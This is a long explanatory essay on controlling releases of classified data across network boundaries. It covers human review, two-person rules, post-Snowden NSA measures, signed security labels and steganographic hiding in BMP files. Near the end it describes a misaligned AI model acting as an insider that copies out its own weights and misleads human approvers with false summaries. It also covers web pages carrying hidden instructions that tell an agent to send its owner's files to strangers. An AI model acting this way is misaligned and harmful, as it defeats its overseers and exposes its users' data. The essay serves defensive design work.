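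Separating the expert from the agent helps because few people know both the programme and where data can be hidden in files. The danger is that each relies on the other. The form still requires the agent to know the guides, so DCSA did not reduce the job to copying. The second person in the room is there mainly to prevent anyone from acting alone, rather than to add expertise.

The instructions for finding hidden data are out of date. The 2020 manual adds a useful step, telling the reviewer to open the spreadsheet behind a chart, but it also tells her to view GIF files in Internet Explorer or Netscape, which its owner had abandoned twelve years earlier. DCSA does warn that menus differ between versions of a program. But new versions can also add places to hide data, and a reviewer who checks only the places on an old list will miss them.

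The legal basis has changed too. The 2006 edition of the government's rulebook for contractors itself described how to review printouts and files. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a notice of December 2020, turned the rulebook into a federal regulation, which took effect on 24 February 2021. The current text on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, requires contractors to certify that their security programmes follow guidelines from the agency that supervises them. Contractors select their security controls under NIST's risk management framework, and the agency must authorise a system before it handles classified data.

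DCSA's process manual gives much of the detail, and the agency plans to update it regularly with a working group that includes industry. *Best Practices for Obtaining & Maintaining an Authorized Information System*, a later briefing for contractors by Neto, treats version 2.2 as the primary guide. More changes may follow, since NISPPAC (2026), the committee through which industry advises the government on these rules, heard in March about a planned modernisation called "NISP 2.0".

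### When a guard must call a person

The transfer procedures cover people who carry files between systems by hand. DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, the agency's web page for contractors, explains that a network connection between systems instead needs information flow controls, such as NIST's AC-4. An enhancement to that control, AC-4(9), adds human review. It appears in NIST's *SP 800-53*, the catalogue that also specifies the filters described earlier.

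*AC-4(9) Human Reviews*, in the online copy at myctrl.tools, requires in one sentence that the owner enforce human review for certain information flows under certain conditions, and leaves the flows and conditions blank. In the accompanying discussion, NIST offers human review for flows that filters cannot decide alone, and lets owners add it wherever they think it necessary.

The control's effect depends almost entirely on how the owner fills in the second blank. If the condition is "whenever the word search finds a match", the reviewer will release harmless messages that the filter stopped by mistake and confirm its correct catches. She will never see the test report with 61 bar in it, because the report matches nothing. If the condition is "always, for free text", she sees the report and has a chance to stop it. An owner who chooses either condition can truthfully claim to enforce human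 review, but only the second condition adopts the view that a reader must decide. AC-4(9) also sets no standard for the reviewer's knowledge or for how much of the data she must read, both of which the Defense Security Service spelled out at length.

The US Air Force's ISSE Guard supports both arrangements. It began in 1988 as the USAFE Guard, which sent out updates on military threats, and was renamed in 1995. It grew to handle more than 140 kinds of file, including office documents, video and chat. When a filter flags a file, the guard moves it from the queue to a reviewer's inbox. Staff can also configure the guard for reliable human review, with one reviewer or two.

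A companion tool shows authors the automatic filters' objections before they submit a file, so they can revise it until it passes. This saves honest authors time and spares reviewers many careless mistakes. It would also let a dishonest author try different wordings until one raised no objection. If reviewers read only what the filters flag, no person would read that file before its release.

### Seeing exactly what the guard will send

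Reliable human review has two conditions: the reviewer must see everything that the guard will send, and nothing may change after she approves it.

The first condition is hard to meet because a reviewer sees only what a program draws on the screen from a file's bytes. White text on a white page is invisible, and so is a line placed beyond the page's edge. A document can carry its own font, in which the code for one letter draws the shape of another, so the words on the screen differ from the words a computer would extract. The reviewer and the recipient may also use programs that draw the same file differently.

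The remedy is to reduce the file to a form so simple that it can be displayed in only one way. The Air Force Research Laboratory built X-ARBITOR, the ISSE Guard's successor, to take apart nested files layer by layer so that its filters can inspect each piece. But the reviewer has to see the same pieces, so if a presentation yields forty, she has forty things to read.

A deliberate leaker can still hide data in a simple file format. An uncompressed colour picture in the BMP format, a thousand pixels wide and high, stores three million brightness values. Changing the last binary digit of each would be invisible to the eye, yet it would carry about 375,000 bytes, enough for a book of some 200 pages of plain text. BMP is one of the five formats that DCSA accepts, and DCSA's viewing instructions would not reveal the hidden data. Printing and scanning the picture would destroy most of the hidden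 message, which is another argument for paper. Reviewers could not find the message by looking more carefully, so reliable human review mainly protects against honest mistakes and crude concealment.

The second condition, that nothing may change after approval, is easier to meet by technical means. The guard can compute a hash, a short number that in practice changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, from the exact bytes shown to the reviewer. She digitally signs the hash when she approves the file. Just before sending, the release program recomputes the hash, checks the signature and blocks the file if either check fails. Filters that rewrite a file or delete part of it must therefore run before the review, and any later check may only pass the file or stop it.

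The reviewer's signature protects the file only if her screen showed the file she was signing. Malicious software on her computer could display a harmless report while submitting the hash of a secret one for her to sign. The viewer and the signing program therefore need to run on a component that ordinary software on the high side cannot alter. X-ARBITOR uses cryptography to enforce the sequence of filters, and it accepts signed policies, which makes it harder to skip a check or add an unauthorized rule. Its fact sheet lists reliable human review as a supported function but doesn't describe how the system protects what the reviewer sees.

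### The Pentagon's doubts about human classifiers

People can also be wrong about what is secret, and in October 2026 the Pentagon cited such errors as a reason to automate. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the first limited deployment is due within 180 days. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the single reference for original classification decisions, in which an official decides for the first time that a fact is secret. By late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) had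 reported a rollout meant to help the department manage its growing volume of classified material.

An Air Force notice to industry in August had described hundreds of officials making original classification decisions with outdated programs, and attributed old documentation, frequent over-classification and high error rates to those programs. The expert reader applies what those officials wrote. If the guide for the underwater vehicle is ten years old, even the most careful reviewer will protect facts that no longer matter and may release new ones that do, and every other reviewer who follows the guide will make the same mistakes. But the Air Force was seeking a replacement for the process it criticised, and the notice gave no measured error rate, so it is weak evidence that software would do better. There is some experimental evidence on a separate question, how often trained readers miss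 a secret that is in front of them.

The volume of material is a stronger argument for automation. The same notice mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At two minutes a page, reviewing the backlog would take about 4.7 million hours, or a year's work for some 2,600 people, not counting new material.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling, and that most information is not so sensitive that a mistake would matter much. He also warned that an AI system could misclassify material faster than people do, and that an adversary might piece a secret together from separately declassified items. His first two points favour having software handle most documents and experts read the sensitive ones. That only works if the software can identify the sensitive documents, including ones like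 the harmless-looking test report.

Feinberg's order concerns classifying and declassifying documents, so it does not put ACME in charge of a guard between two networks. But classifying a document and reviewing a release require similar judgement, since both involve deciding whether a text contains a secret fact. An accurate, current and searchable reference would help a human reviewer even if no model ever approved a release. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's questions about which AI models the trial would use and whether it had concerns about using them on sensitive information.

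## The view that no one person should be able to release

An expert reader can catch a colleague's honest mistake, but she is also the person best placed to leak. She knows which facts are secret, which words the filter searches for and where a file can hide data, and she has the authority to send it. Supporters of two-person release conclude that nobody should be able to complete a release alone. A dishonest insider would then have to recruit or deceive a colleague, and either attempt could expose her. The second person might also notice something an honest first reader missed.

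This view gained most of its support from leaks by insiders. The technology news site eWeek reported that the Army private now known as Chelsea Manning had described copying files from SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret-level network, onto a CD labelled as music by Lady Gaga. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). Neither leaker asked a reviewer for permission, so a two-person rule works only if the owner also blocks every way of exporting data without a second person.

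### Being present, approving and reviewing

News reports use "two-man rule" for three different arrangements. Under two-person integrity, nobody may be alone with a protected item or act alone on it. Under dual authorization, a system runs a command only after two authorized people approve it. In a second independent review, two people each read the file and judge it separately.

| Rule | What the second person does | What it can stop | What gets past it |
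|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person integrity | Stays with the first person and watches | Theft or tampering by someone working alone | A secret inside a file that both people think is harmless |
| Dual authorization | Approves the command before the system runs it | A command from one insider or one stolen account | An approver who says yes without looking |
| Second independent review | Reads the whole file and judges it | A first reader's oversight or crude leak | Data that neither reader can see, or a fact that both think is public |

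Suppose a dishonest engineer wants to send the steel supplier the test report that gives away the underwater vehicle's depth. A companion in the room would see him copy one file with an innocent name and notice nothing wrong. A manager approving the transfer from her own desk might see only the file name and the destination. A second reviewer who knew the programme would recognise that "61 bar" reveals the depth and stop the report. But if she approved a clean version and left, the engineer could add another file to the disk, which a companion in the room could prevent. An owner who fears both secrets in reviewed files and the addition of unreviewed ones needs more than one of these rules.

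NIST's control AC-3(2) requires a system's owner to enforce dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions that the owner chooses. The catalogue also lists dual authorization under the protection of audit records, as AU-9(5), and under restrictions on changing a system, as CM-5(4). Both matter to a guard because an insider who, acting alone, can rewrite the format whitelist or delete the log afterwards does not need a second person to approve his file.

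Two people can also conspire. In its discussion of AC-3(2), NIST suggests that owners consider rotating the duty to reduce this risk. But rotation also makes it more likely that two willing leakers will work together at some point. General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress in 2013 that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators, as The Washington Times (2013) reported. If two of a thousand administrators were willing to leak and the agency assigned permanent pairs at random, the chance that those two would be paired would be about 0.1%. If it drew new pairs every day, the chance that they would be paired at least once in a year of 250 working days would be about 22%. Rotation helps only because one shift gives two strangers little time to discover that they could trust each other with a crime, whereas a permanent pair would have years.

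### SIPRNet after the 2010 leaks

On 27 November 2010, US Cyber Command issued Communications Tasking Order 10-133, which required military organisations to disable writing to removable media, such as CDs and flash drives, by default on every SIPRNet machine. The U.S. Army Information Technology Agency's *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet* (2010) told users that unauthorised transfers "routinely occur" on classified networks. The agency disabled writing on its own machines on 8 December. Only its executive director could approve exceptions, and applicants had to name the people and machines involved.

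*Wikileaks*, a statement by Pentagon spokesman Bryan Whitman (2010), described the wider plan the day after the order. The Pentagon had directed its organisations to move data from classified to unclassified systems only on a limited number of machines in central, supervised locations, which the statement compared to kiosks, and to adopt two-person handling rules for those transfers. The measures depend on one another. A second person could not have checked every transfer while any of the hundreds of thousands of people on SIPRNet could burn a CD at a desk.

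By March 2011 the department had disabled writing on all but about 12% of SIPRNet machines, according to testimony by two senior Pentagon officials, *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011). They said the remaining machines operated under strict controls, "such as using designated kiosks with two-person controls", and that security software reported every write and every unauthorised attempt in real time. The plan had been to leave only a small number of machines able to write. Takai and Ferguson gave no total, but the network had 400,000 to 500,000 users, so 12% probably meant thousands of machines. They also did not make clear how many of those had a second person present.

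Not every set of instructions included the two-person part of the plan. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks*, a voluntary guide to complying with CTO 10-133, called for an approved list of people who could write files from SIPRNet. It also called for a logbook recording who wanted each download and who performed it. The two names could help an investigator, but neither person had to approve the other's action, and the checklist did not bar one person from filling both roles.

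Inspectors still enforce the order. STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), a copy of a Pentagon inspection checklist dated June 2026, lists five things for them to confirm: that writing is off by default, that exceptions go through the security software, that an official has approved everyone who may transfer data, that a security manager keeps the list of names, and that the site has approved written procedures. None of the five mentions a second person, so a site could pass this inspection while letting each approved person work alone. A site's own procedures may still require a second person, and DCSA's 2020 manual requires two people for contractors' transfers.

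### Putting the second person into the system

Software can enforce a second review more reliably than a procedure can, because it can block a release until another person has approved the file. Route Fifty's *DIA message system slashes clearance-level red tape* describes such a system at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). In its Multi-Domain Dissemination System, one person assembles a package of documents and another must review it before release. About 200,000 people, mostly in intelligence agencies, were connected to the system, and use was growing by about 30% a year.

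The usual objection to a second reviewer is delay, which could be fatal if soldiers are waiting for a warning. The DIA's answer was to let staff have a document reviewed in advance and hold it ready to go to the lower domain "at a moment's notice". This works for maps, standing instructions and background reports, but not for a ship's position from ten minutes ago, because nobody could have reviewed it before the ship was there.

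According to CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, each path through the Air Force's ISSE Guard can have its own security policy, so an owner could require two reviewers only for the most sensitive traffic. The reviewing function runs on a web server that handles files people submit. Some applications, such as those that copy databases or send video, can connect to the guard without going through this server. The guard still filters their data, but a two-reviewer rule on the web server would not cover it.

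### The NSA's rule after 2013

Bruce Schneier recalls in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* (2013) that the US Navy adopted two-person control for encryption keys after John Walker, a warrant officer, sold keys to the Soviet Union. After Snowden's leak, NSA director Keith Alexander announced a similar rule for the agency. System administrators would be able to access or move key information only with another administrator present, and server rooms would stay locked unless two people entered. Alexander said the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

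Reporters described the rule differently. Tim Sampson of the Daily Dot wrote that a second person would have to be on hand when anyone copied data to a portable device, which is two-person integrity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA to implement 'two-man rule' in wake of Snowden leak* described a second person approving each attempt to reach sensitive information, which is dual authorization. Neither version required the second person to read the files and judge whether they were fit to leave. That was reasonable for a rule aimed at administrators, who had no legitimate reason to export intelligence reports.

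The NSA struggled to carry out the rule. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported in August 2016 that the agency had only partially implemented two-person access to its data centres and machine rooms. Auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment at three, including the new Utah Data Center. Even if two people must enter a room together, one can easily steal data from an open rack when the other looks away. The agency had also not effectively reduced the number of its data transfer agents. The technology news site Motherboard reported in its coverage of the audit that the NSA had no reliable list of people authorised to move data on removable media. Without such a list, a guard at the door cannot tell whether the second person is entitled to be there.

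Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the NSA's inspector general had again found two-person controls improperly implemented. The inspector general's report for October 2018 to March 2019 repeated the finding, according to ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019). Christopher Burgess, a former CIA officer, found it again in a later report, which mentioned a review due to begin by the end of 2021. These audits concern access to rooms, and the public versions do not give the number of times anyone was alone with the equipment. They are good evidence that a large agency can order a two-person rule and still not have it properly in place years later, but they do not measure how well the rule works where staff follow it.

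Cost is one reason for the gap. In a separate essay, *Protecting Against Leakers*, Schneier estimated that two-person control "can double personnel costs". He argued that the best defence was to limit the number of trusted people, and noted that Alexander was trying to cut the number of administrators by 90%. An agency with fewer administrators can also more easily afford to pair them.

### How much a second reader adds

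Two honest readers can also catch each other's mistakes, although, as with duplicate filters, they gain less if they tend to make the same ones. Suppose each reader misses 20% of the files that should not leave. If their misses are unrelated, one reader would release 200 of 1,000 forbidden files, and the pair would release 40 (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%).

Readers who work from the same outdated classification guide, or open files in the same program, will make some of the same mistakes. Suppose that half of each reader's misses have a shared cause, so that both readers miss those files. That accounts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the files. Each reader also misses another 10% for reasons of their own, and these misses coincide in about 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. Together the readers miss about 11%, or 110 files out of 1,000. The second reader still helps, but the pair release nearly three times as many secrets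 as the simple calculation suggested.

Adding a third reader who shares the same blind spot would reduce the figure only from 11% to about 10.1%. Removing half of the shared causes would do more. If only a quarter of each reader's misses were shared, two readers would miss 5% plus 0.15 × 0.15, or about 7%. An owner could do this by having the readers use different viewing programs and record their verdicts before they talk to each other. Under DCSA's division of work between a subject expert and a transfer agent, each kind of error gets one check if the expert looks only for secret facts and the agent only for hidden data.

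The second reader also stops some files that should leave. If each reader wrongly blocks 5% of permitted files, and either can block a release, the pair may block almost 10%.

This arithmetic doesn't hold if one of the readers is the leaker. He will always approve his own file, so only the honest reader can stop it, and she misses at least 20%. She probably misses more, because he can choose wording that he expects her to overlook. When a dishonest employee assembles a package in the DIA's system, it gets one honest reading. Ensuring two honest readings of every file, even if one person involved is dishonest, requires three people.

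Hospitals have tested double checking more than armies have, since many require two nurses to check certain drugs. Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted two errors in a simulated emergency. A wrong dose was noticed by 9% of nurses checking alone and 33% of pairs. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. The trial had only about forty pairs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Nurses could see the wrong vial from its label, but they had to do a calculation to notice the wrong dose. A reviewer would also have to do a calculation to find the secret in the hull test report.

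Double checks in a working hospital gave a less encouraging result. Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, observed nearly 300 nurses giving more than 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses usually performed the required double checks, but almost never independently, because the first nurse had already told the second what to expect. These checks did not significantly reduce errors compared with a single check. A release reviewer who sees a colleague's approval before examining a file is in much the same position as the second nurse.

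People may also try less hard when they believe somebody else is doing the same job. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, asked blindfolded students wearing headphones to shout as loudly as they could. Students who wrongly believed one other person was shouting with them produced 82% as much sound as they did alone, and those who believed five others were shouting produced 74%. Shouting is very different from reading a technical report, and none of these experiments tested people releasing secret files. But a modest loss of effort could cancel the benefit of a second reader. If knowing about each other raised both readers' miss rates from 20% to 35%, and half of the misses were still shared, the pair would miss about 21%, slightly more than one reader working alone.

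### Two people and a model's weights

The fullest public proposal for applying these rules to AI is a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is meant to protect AI systems against the most capable states, which are assumed to spend up to $1 billion and the work of about 1,000 experts on one operation. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit behind the draft, worked with security staff from AI companies. It lists the security chief of OpenAI and a deputy security chief of Anthropic as contributors, but says that being listed does not mean endorsement.

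The draft adopts NIST's dual authorization control and applies it mainly to operations on the most sensitive models and on the encryption keys that protect them. At least one of the two people approving an operation on weights must be a custodian, someone vetted at the highest of five levels. The draft also requires two-person integrity in the hardened rooms that house the network, meaning that two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone below the custodian level, including vendors and staff one level down, needs a continuous escort and a log of their activities.

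Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to make a system enforce dual authorization. One is a workflow that waits for several approvals, but whoever controls the workflow software may be able to skip the wait. The other is split knowledge, in which each custodian holds only part of the key that decrypts the weights. In the simplest version, the company gives one custodian a random string as long as the key and the other the result of combining that string with the key. Either piece alone reveals nothing about the key, and together they rebuild it. To avoid losing access when someone is ill, the company could issue five pieces, any two of which are enough, but then ten pairs of custodians could collude instead of one. Split knowledge also stops protecting the key once a machine has rebuilt it, so the software on that machine has to be trustworthy.

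The draft presents dual authorization partly as a way to compensate for weak vetting. A private company cannot investigate its staff as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough at this level. Their argument is sound for a lone employee who turns against the company, but it is weaker against a foreign intelligence service, which may be able to get two agents past a company's vetting if it can get one past. Because both custodians would have passed the same vetting process, the chance that both are bad could be far higher than the square of the chance that one is.

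AI companies have published much less detail about their own practice. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes requiring several people to approve grants of access to the storage that holds its research models' weights. Requiring approval for each grant is weaker than requiring it for each use. Unless another control intervenes, a person who has been granted access can use it alone until it expires, and the people who approved the grant will not see what he copies.

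The draft also counts a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out. It leaves specific defences for later versions. Two-person approval should help against such a model, because the model cannot approve a release on either person's behalf. But if both approvers rely on the model's own summary of the files they are releasing, a misleading summary would deceive them both, and the second approval would add almost no protection.

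Dual authorization works better for weights than for most other things that leave an enclave. Weights move rarely, and under the draft a transfer too big for the enclave's limited outbound link has to travel on encrypted physical media, which two people can carry and watch. The approvers already know that the file is the most sensitive thing the company owns, so they need to check only who wants the copy, where it is going and whether the destination is as well protected as the enclave. An evaluation report needs a second reader who understands it, and a company that sends out millions of answers cannot have two people approve each one.

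## The view that a trusted label should decide

Supporters of security labels want people to judge data once, when they create it, instead of at every release. The creator labels each item, and a digital signature binds the label to it. At each release, a guard only has to check the signature and apply a rule to the label.

The argument for a trusted label is that authors usually know more about their information than later reviewers do. The engineer who wrote the hull test report knows that it gives away the vehicle's operating depth, but a reviewer would have to work that out for every release. If the engineer marks the report SECRET when she saves it, every later guard will stop it on the label alone. Haakseth (2012), in *SOA Pilot 2011*, a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), recommends labelling as close to the source as possible, because the people and systems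 that produce information are often best placed to judge it.

A guard can also check the label of a file it cannot parse, so the same device can handle ship positions, photographs and databases. In *Information sharing across security domains*, Nordbotten, Mancini and colleagues (2015) compared several ways of connecting networks for FFI and found that a guard that reads labels can protect much better than a simple filter against deliberate leaks by an insider or planted software, provided the labels are correct. Planted software that avoids every forbidden word still cannot sign a label without the key.

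### What a label holds

NATO intends every data asset to carry a security label in the format set by STANAG 4774, bound to the data as STANAG 4778 specifies. Isode (2026) gives a sample label written for a multinational trial in June 2025. The label lists its security policy (CWIX25), a classification under that policy (SECRET), and one category, "Releasable To", with the value AUS for Australia. It also includes its creation date and a review date in 2034.

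A label has to name its policy because SECRET can mean different things to different owners. Categories refine the level. A permissive category widens the readership, as "Releasable To" does for each country it lists, and a restrictive one narrows it, much as NATO's ATOMAL marking limits access to people cleared for atomic information. In the draft standards that Haakseth helped to write, which have nearly the same structure, a label can also specify the label that will replace it. A convoy's sailing date could be SECRET until the convoy sails and UNCLASSIFIED afterwards, without anyone having to relabel it.

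US intelligence agencies have a comparable standard, which dates from the late 1990s. *Information Security Marking Metadata*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), describes a specification that sets the permitted markings and how to write them in XML. Authors can mark single paragraphs as well as whole documents. ODNI expects such markings, once bound to the data, to help automate some of the exchange decisions that people now make. It also wants software to check that each marking uses permitted values and follows the rules. This check would reject a classification level that does not exist but accept a Secret paragraph marked Unclassified.

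### How a signature ties the label to the data

Haakseth distinguishes two kinds of binding. A loose binding is only a link, such as a label in a file's header, and anyone who can edit the file can change it. A strong binding adds a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It works in four steps:

1. The labelling program puts the data into a standard layout and computes its hash, *H(d)*.
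2. It joins the hash to the label *L* and signs the two together with its private key *k*, which gives *s* = Sign(*k*, *H(d)* + *L*).
3. It stores the label and the signature with the data, or in a separate record that points to both.
4. The guard recomputes the hash from the file it has received and checks *s* against that hash and that label. It also checks the signer's certificate, which ties the public key to a named person or machine, in case it has expired or someone has revoked it.

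The signature has to cover both the label and the data. If it covered only the label, a thief could attach a genuine UNCLASSIFIED label to a secret report. If it covered only the data, he could change the report's label from SECRET to UNCLASSIFIED.

The protection stays with the item. Gjertsen (2013), in *Concept for trusted binding of metadata to data*, another FFI report, points out that a signed item can sit on an ordinary, untrusted computer and still leave later under its original label, as long as nobody has altered it. But legitimate edits also break the signature. When Haakseth's prototype guard cut a secret part out of a message, the signature no longer matched the rest. The guard could drop the message, sign the new version itself or send it unsigned. Haakseth chose to send it unsigned because the two networks had no common way to verify signatures, so the recipients got the data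 without proof of its level.

### One label at the guard

Suppose the shipyard engineer sends the pump supplier the two-page parts list. The label below is invented. The first four rows belong to the label and the last two to the binding.

| Part | Value | Guard's check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | NORTHYARD | Same policy as the guard's own | Pass |
| Classification | UNCLASSIFIED | No higher than the supplier's network | Pass |
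| Releasable to | PUMP SUPPLIERS | Includes this supplier | Pass |
| Review date | 2 March 2028 | Still in the future | Pass |
| Hash | 9f3c…07 | Equals the hash of the submitted file | Pass |
| Signature | Marking station 4 | Valid, with a current certificate | Pass |

The guard removes the label and sends the list. If the engineer moved this label to the hull test report, the hash would not match and the guard would stop the report. It would also stop a report with no label, since unlabelled data may be classified. But if he marked the report UNCLASSIFIED by mistake at the marking station, it would pass all six checks.

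Haakseth's prototype compared levels in this way, releasing anything at or below a set ceiling. Isode's guard accepts only labels that exactly match an entry on a list. It doesn't have to interpret the policy, so it can be simpler, and it stops any combination nobody foresaw. It will also stop harmless items whose authors chose an unusual but valid combination.

FFI tested the prototype in a laboratory in spring 2011, with a guard between simulated Secret and Restricted networks. The Secret side had the positions of a vehicle, three soldiers on foot and a drone. The drone's position carried a Secret label, so the guard removed it, and the map on the Restricted side showed the other four. The guard also deleted the label, because the soldiers could infer from a leftover label what kind of data was missing. The trial showed that a guard can enforce labels on parts of a message. It did not test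 whether the labels were right, because the software marked everything from certain systems Secret and the rest Restricted. The team also did not try to forge anything, and it had switched off certificate checking.

### Why the guard is easier to trust than the label

A signature proves who attached a label, but the signer may have chosen the wrong level. Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues (2017), in *Data Leakage Prevention for Secure Cross-Domain Information Exchange*, call this a weakness of the whole approach. Engineers can build the guard to high assurance, meaning well-founded confidence that it does its job, but they write that getting the same confidence in the labels "easily becomes a hard problem in practical scenarios".

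Checking a signature and comparing two levels are small, fixed operations that an evaluator can examine closely. FFI followed its prototype with a design that Haakseth, Nordbotten and colleagues (2015) presented in *A high assurance cross-domain guard for use in Service-Oriented Architectures*. Whether a label is correct, however, depends on the author's knowledge, care and honesty, and on the software on her computer. Engelstad (2015), in *Security challenges with cross-domain information exchange*, likewise observes that release based on such metadata relies on the tools that produce it as well as on the guards.

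Labelling errors can cause far more spills than guard failures, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose staff submit 2,000 secret items a year to a guard and give one in a hundred of them too low a label. The guard will release those 20 items while working as designed. If it also fails once in a million checks, it will release about 0.002 more a year. Halving the labelling errors would prevent ten spills a year, whereas making the guard ten times more reliable would prevent almost none.

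Guards therefore often check the data against a word list to catch wrong labels. Kongsgård and colleagues (2017) propose using machine learning to infer which words to look for from classified documents, and warn that a naive version is open to manipulation. Such checks give up part of the original argument, because they again rely on a guess about what the data means. But they apply only to items that somebody has already labelled as releasable, so a correct label still stops a secret that the check would miss.

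### Marking stations

Many wrong labels could come from the computer where the author applies them. Gjertsen explains that military information systems are typically standard products running in "system high" mode, in which every item takes the network's highest level by default. Nobody has verified that such software keeps information at different levels separate. A user who labels a file in her word processor cannot be sure what the software signed. The file may contain a more secret passage that she did not mean to include, or malicious software may have replaced it.

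Gjertsen's remedy is a separate, trusted marking station outside the ordinary system. The user sends a file to the station, which shows it on a screen that her own computer cannot tamper with. She reads the file and picks a level, and the station signs the file and label together. His standard for the station is "what you see is what you mark". Only items below the network's own level need this step, since the system can automatically give everything else the highest label.

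The station has the same problem as a guard with a human reviewer, because a Word or PowerPoint file can contain data the screen does not show. A reviewer's approval covers one transfer, whereas a label stays valid for every later transfer too. This saves work, but one bad label will get a file past every guard that trusts the station. Revoking the station's certificate would stop the file, along with everything the station had labelled correctly.

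Labelling by hand is also slow. Hammer, Kongsgård and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic security classification by machine learning for cross-domain information exchange*, report that most data in a defence network has no label and that people find labelling laborious. Gjertsen concedes that manual steps conflict with NATO's aim of getting information to everyone in time, but he expects them to remain necessary for a long while.

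Nordbotten and colleagues say that an item's content or origin can justify its label without relying on the word of the item's author. Origin is easier to automate. If a system only holds Restricted data, a small trusted component can mark everything it produces Restricted without reading it. The framework in *Policy-based labelling* (Kongsgård, Nordbotten and Fauskanger, 2015) can combine a content check, the user's own statement, a record of how information has flowed and the circumstances of the request before it assigns a label. This makes a careless or dishonest author less dangerous, but somebody still has to decide how much each kind of evidence should count.

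### Why inherited labels drift upward

People and programs constantly make new items out of old ones, and each new item needs its own label. The safe rule is to give it the highest label among its inputs, because any of them may have shaped it. Under this rule, if an analyst reads forty unclassified articles and one Secret cable, her summary is labeled Secret even if she used nothing from the cable.

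Repeated use of this rule eventually gives nearly every new document the highest label. Suppose 2% of documents are Secret and each new document draws on ten earlier ones, picked at random. The chance that all ten are unclassified is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so 18% of the new documents become Secret. If the next set draws on those in the same way, about 87% become Secret, and in the set after that practically all do. Authors do not pick their sources at random, so labels would rise more slowly in practice, but the rule never lowers a label.

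By the same habit, a paper file traditionally takes the level of its most secret paragraph. Haakseth shows that if a guard removes every Restricted part from a message labelled this way, it removes the whole message. Labelling each part separately avoids this, but the parts of an XML message are nested, so removing a Restricted part also deletes any unclassified part inside it.

One way to slow the drift is to limit what goes into a workspace. *Data Loss Prevention Based on Text Classification in Controlled Environments* (Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2016) describes a controlled environment that records every document a writer imports. Software then judges the new document against those imports instead of against everything on the network. In the paper's tests, this caught more wrongly classified documents when writers had rewritten or summarised the secret material. An owner could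 also use the import record directly and let a workspace that has received only unclassified files produce unclassified documents, but this would not control what writers remembered from elsewhere.

The remaining fix is to have someone lower a label that has risen too far. That person has to read the item and know the subject, so the system still needs a human reviewer.

### Labels in software for AI agents

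In 2025 and 2026, developers returned to labels to control AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to read files, send messages and run programs. A web page that an agent reads may contain hidden instructions to send its owner's files to a stranger. Labels can defend against this even if the model does not recognise the trick, because ordinary software outside the model tracks what the agent has read and checks where its output is going.

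*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes one such system. Each piece of data carries a label for its sensitivity, its owner, and how far the system can trust its source. When an agent combines several pieces, the result takes the highest sensitivity and the lowest trust among them. An input's label still counts even if the model appears not to have used that input. The operator keeps a list of destinations and sets the highest sensitivity each may receive. Unlisted destinations get only ordinary data. The model cannot add a destination to the list or declare one safe.

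Under this design, agents would quickly become unable to send anything, since one sensitive file raises the label of everything that follows. Zhang proposes a one-time release to solve this. For example, an agent that has read a confidential contract might draft a message to the pump supplier, "We can take delivery on 14 May." The contract's label blocks the message. If the operator's rules allow exceptions for that supplier, the system shows a person the message and asks for approval.

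The approval covers only that exact transfer. It records a hash of the message, the destination, the agent, the versions and labels of the message's source files, and a deadline. If the agent changes "14 May" to "15 May", or someone edits the contract before the message goes out, the approval no longer applies. The agent cannot pass it on or use it twice. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the message was sent, the system treats the approval as used and does not resend the message.

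The main difference from downgrading is that the contract keeps its label. An analyst who relabels a document as unclassified opens it to every later reader, including any who would notice something she missed. A one-time release lets one message out once, so a mistaken approval does less damage, but a person must approve each exception. Zhang mentions less strict designs that work out which inputs influenced an answer and regenerate it from fewer of them, so that it can carry a lower label. These would need fewer approvals, but a wrong guess about influence could let a secret out.

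Agent libOS can also use a learned classifier to examine requests, but Zhang does not let the classifier grant a release, which still depends on the labels and fixed rules. The classifier can send a request to a person or withhold automatic approval for a few low-risk operations.

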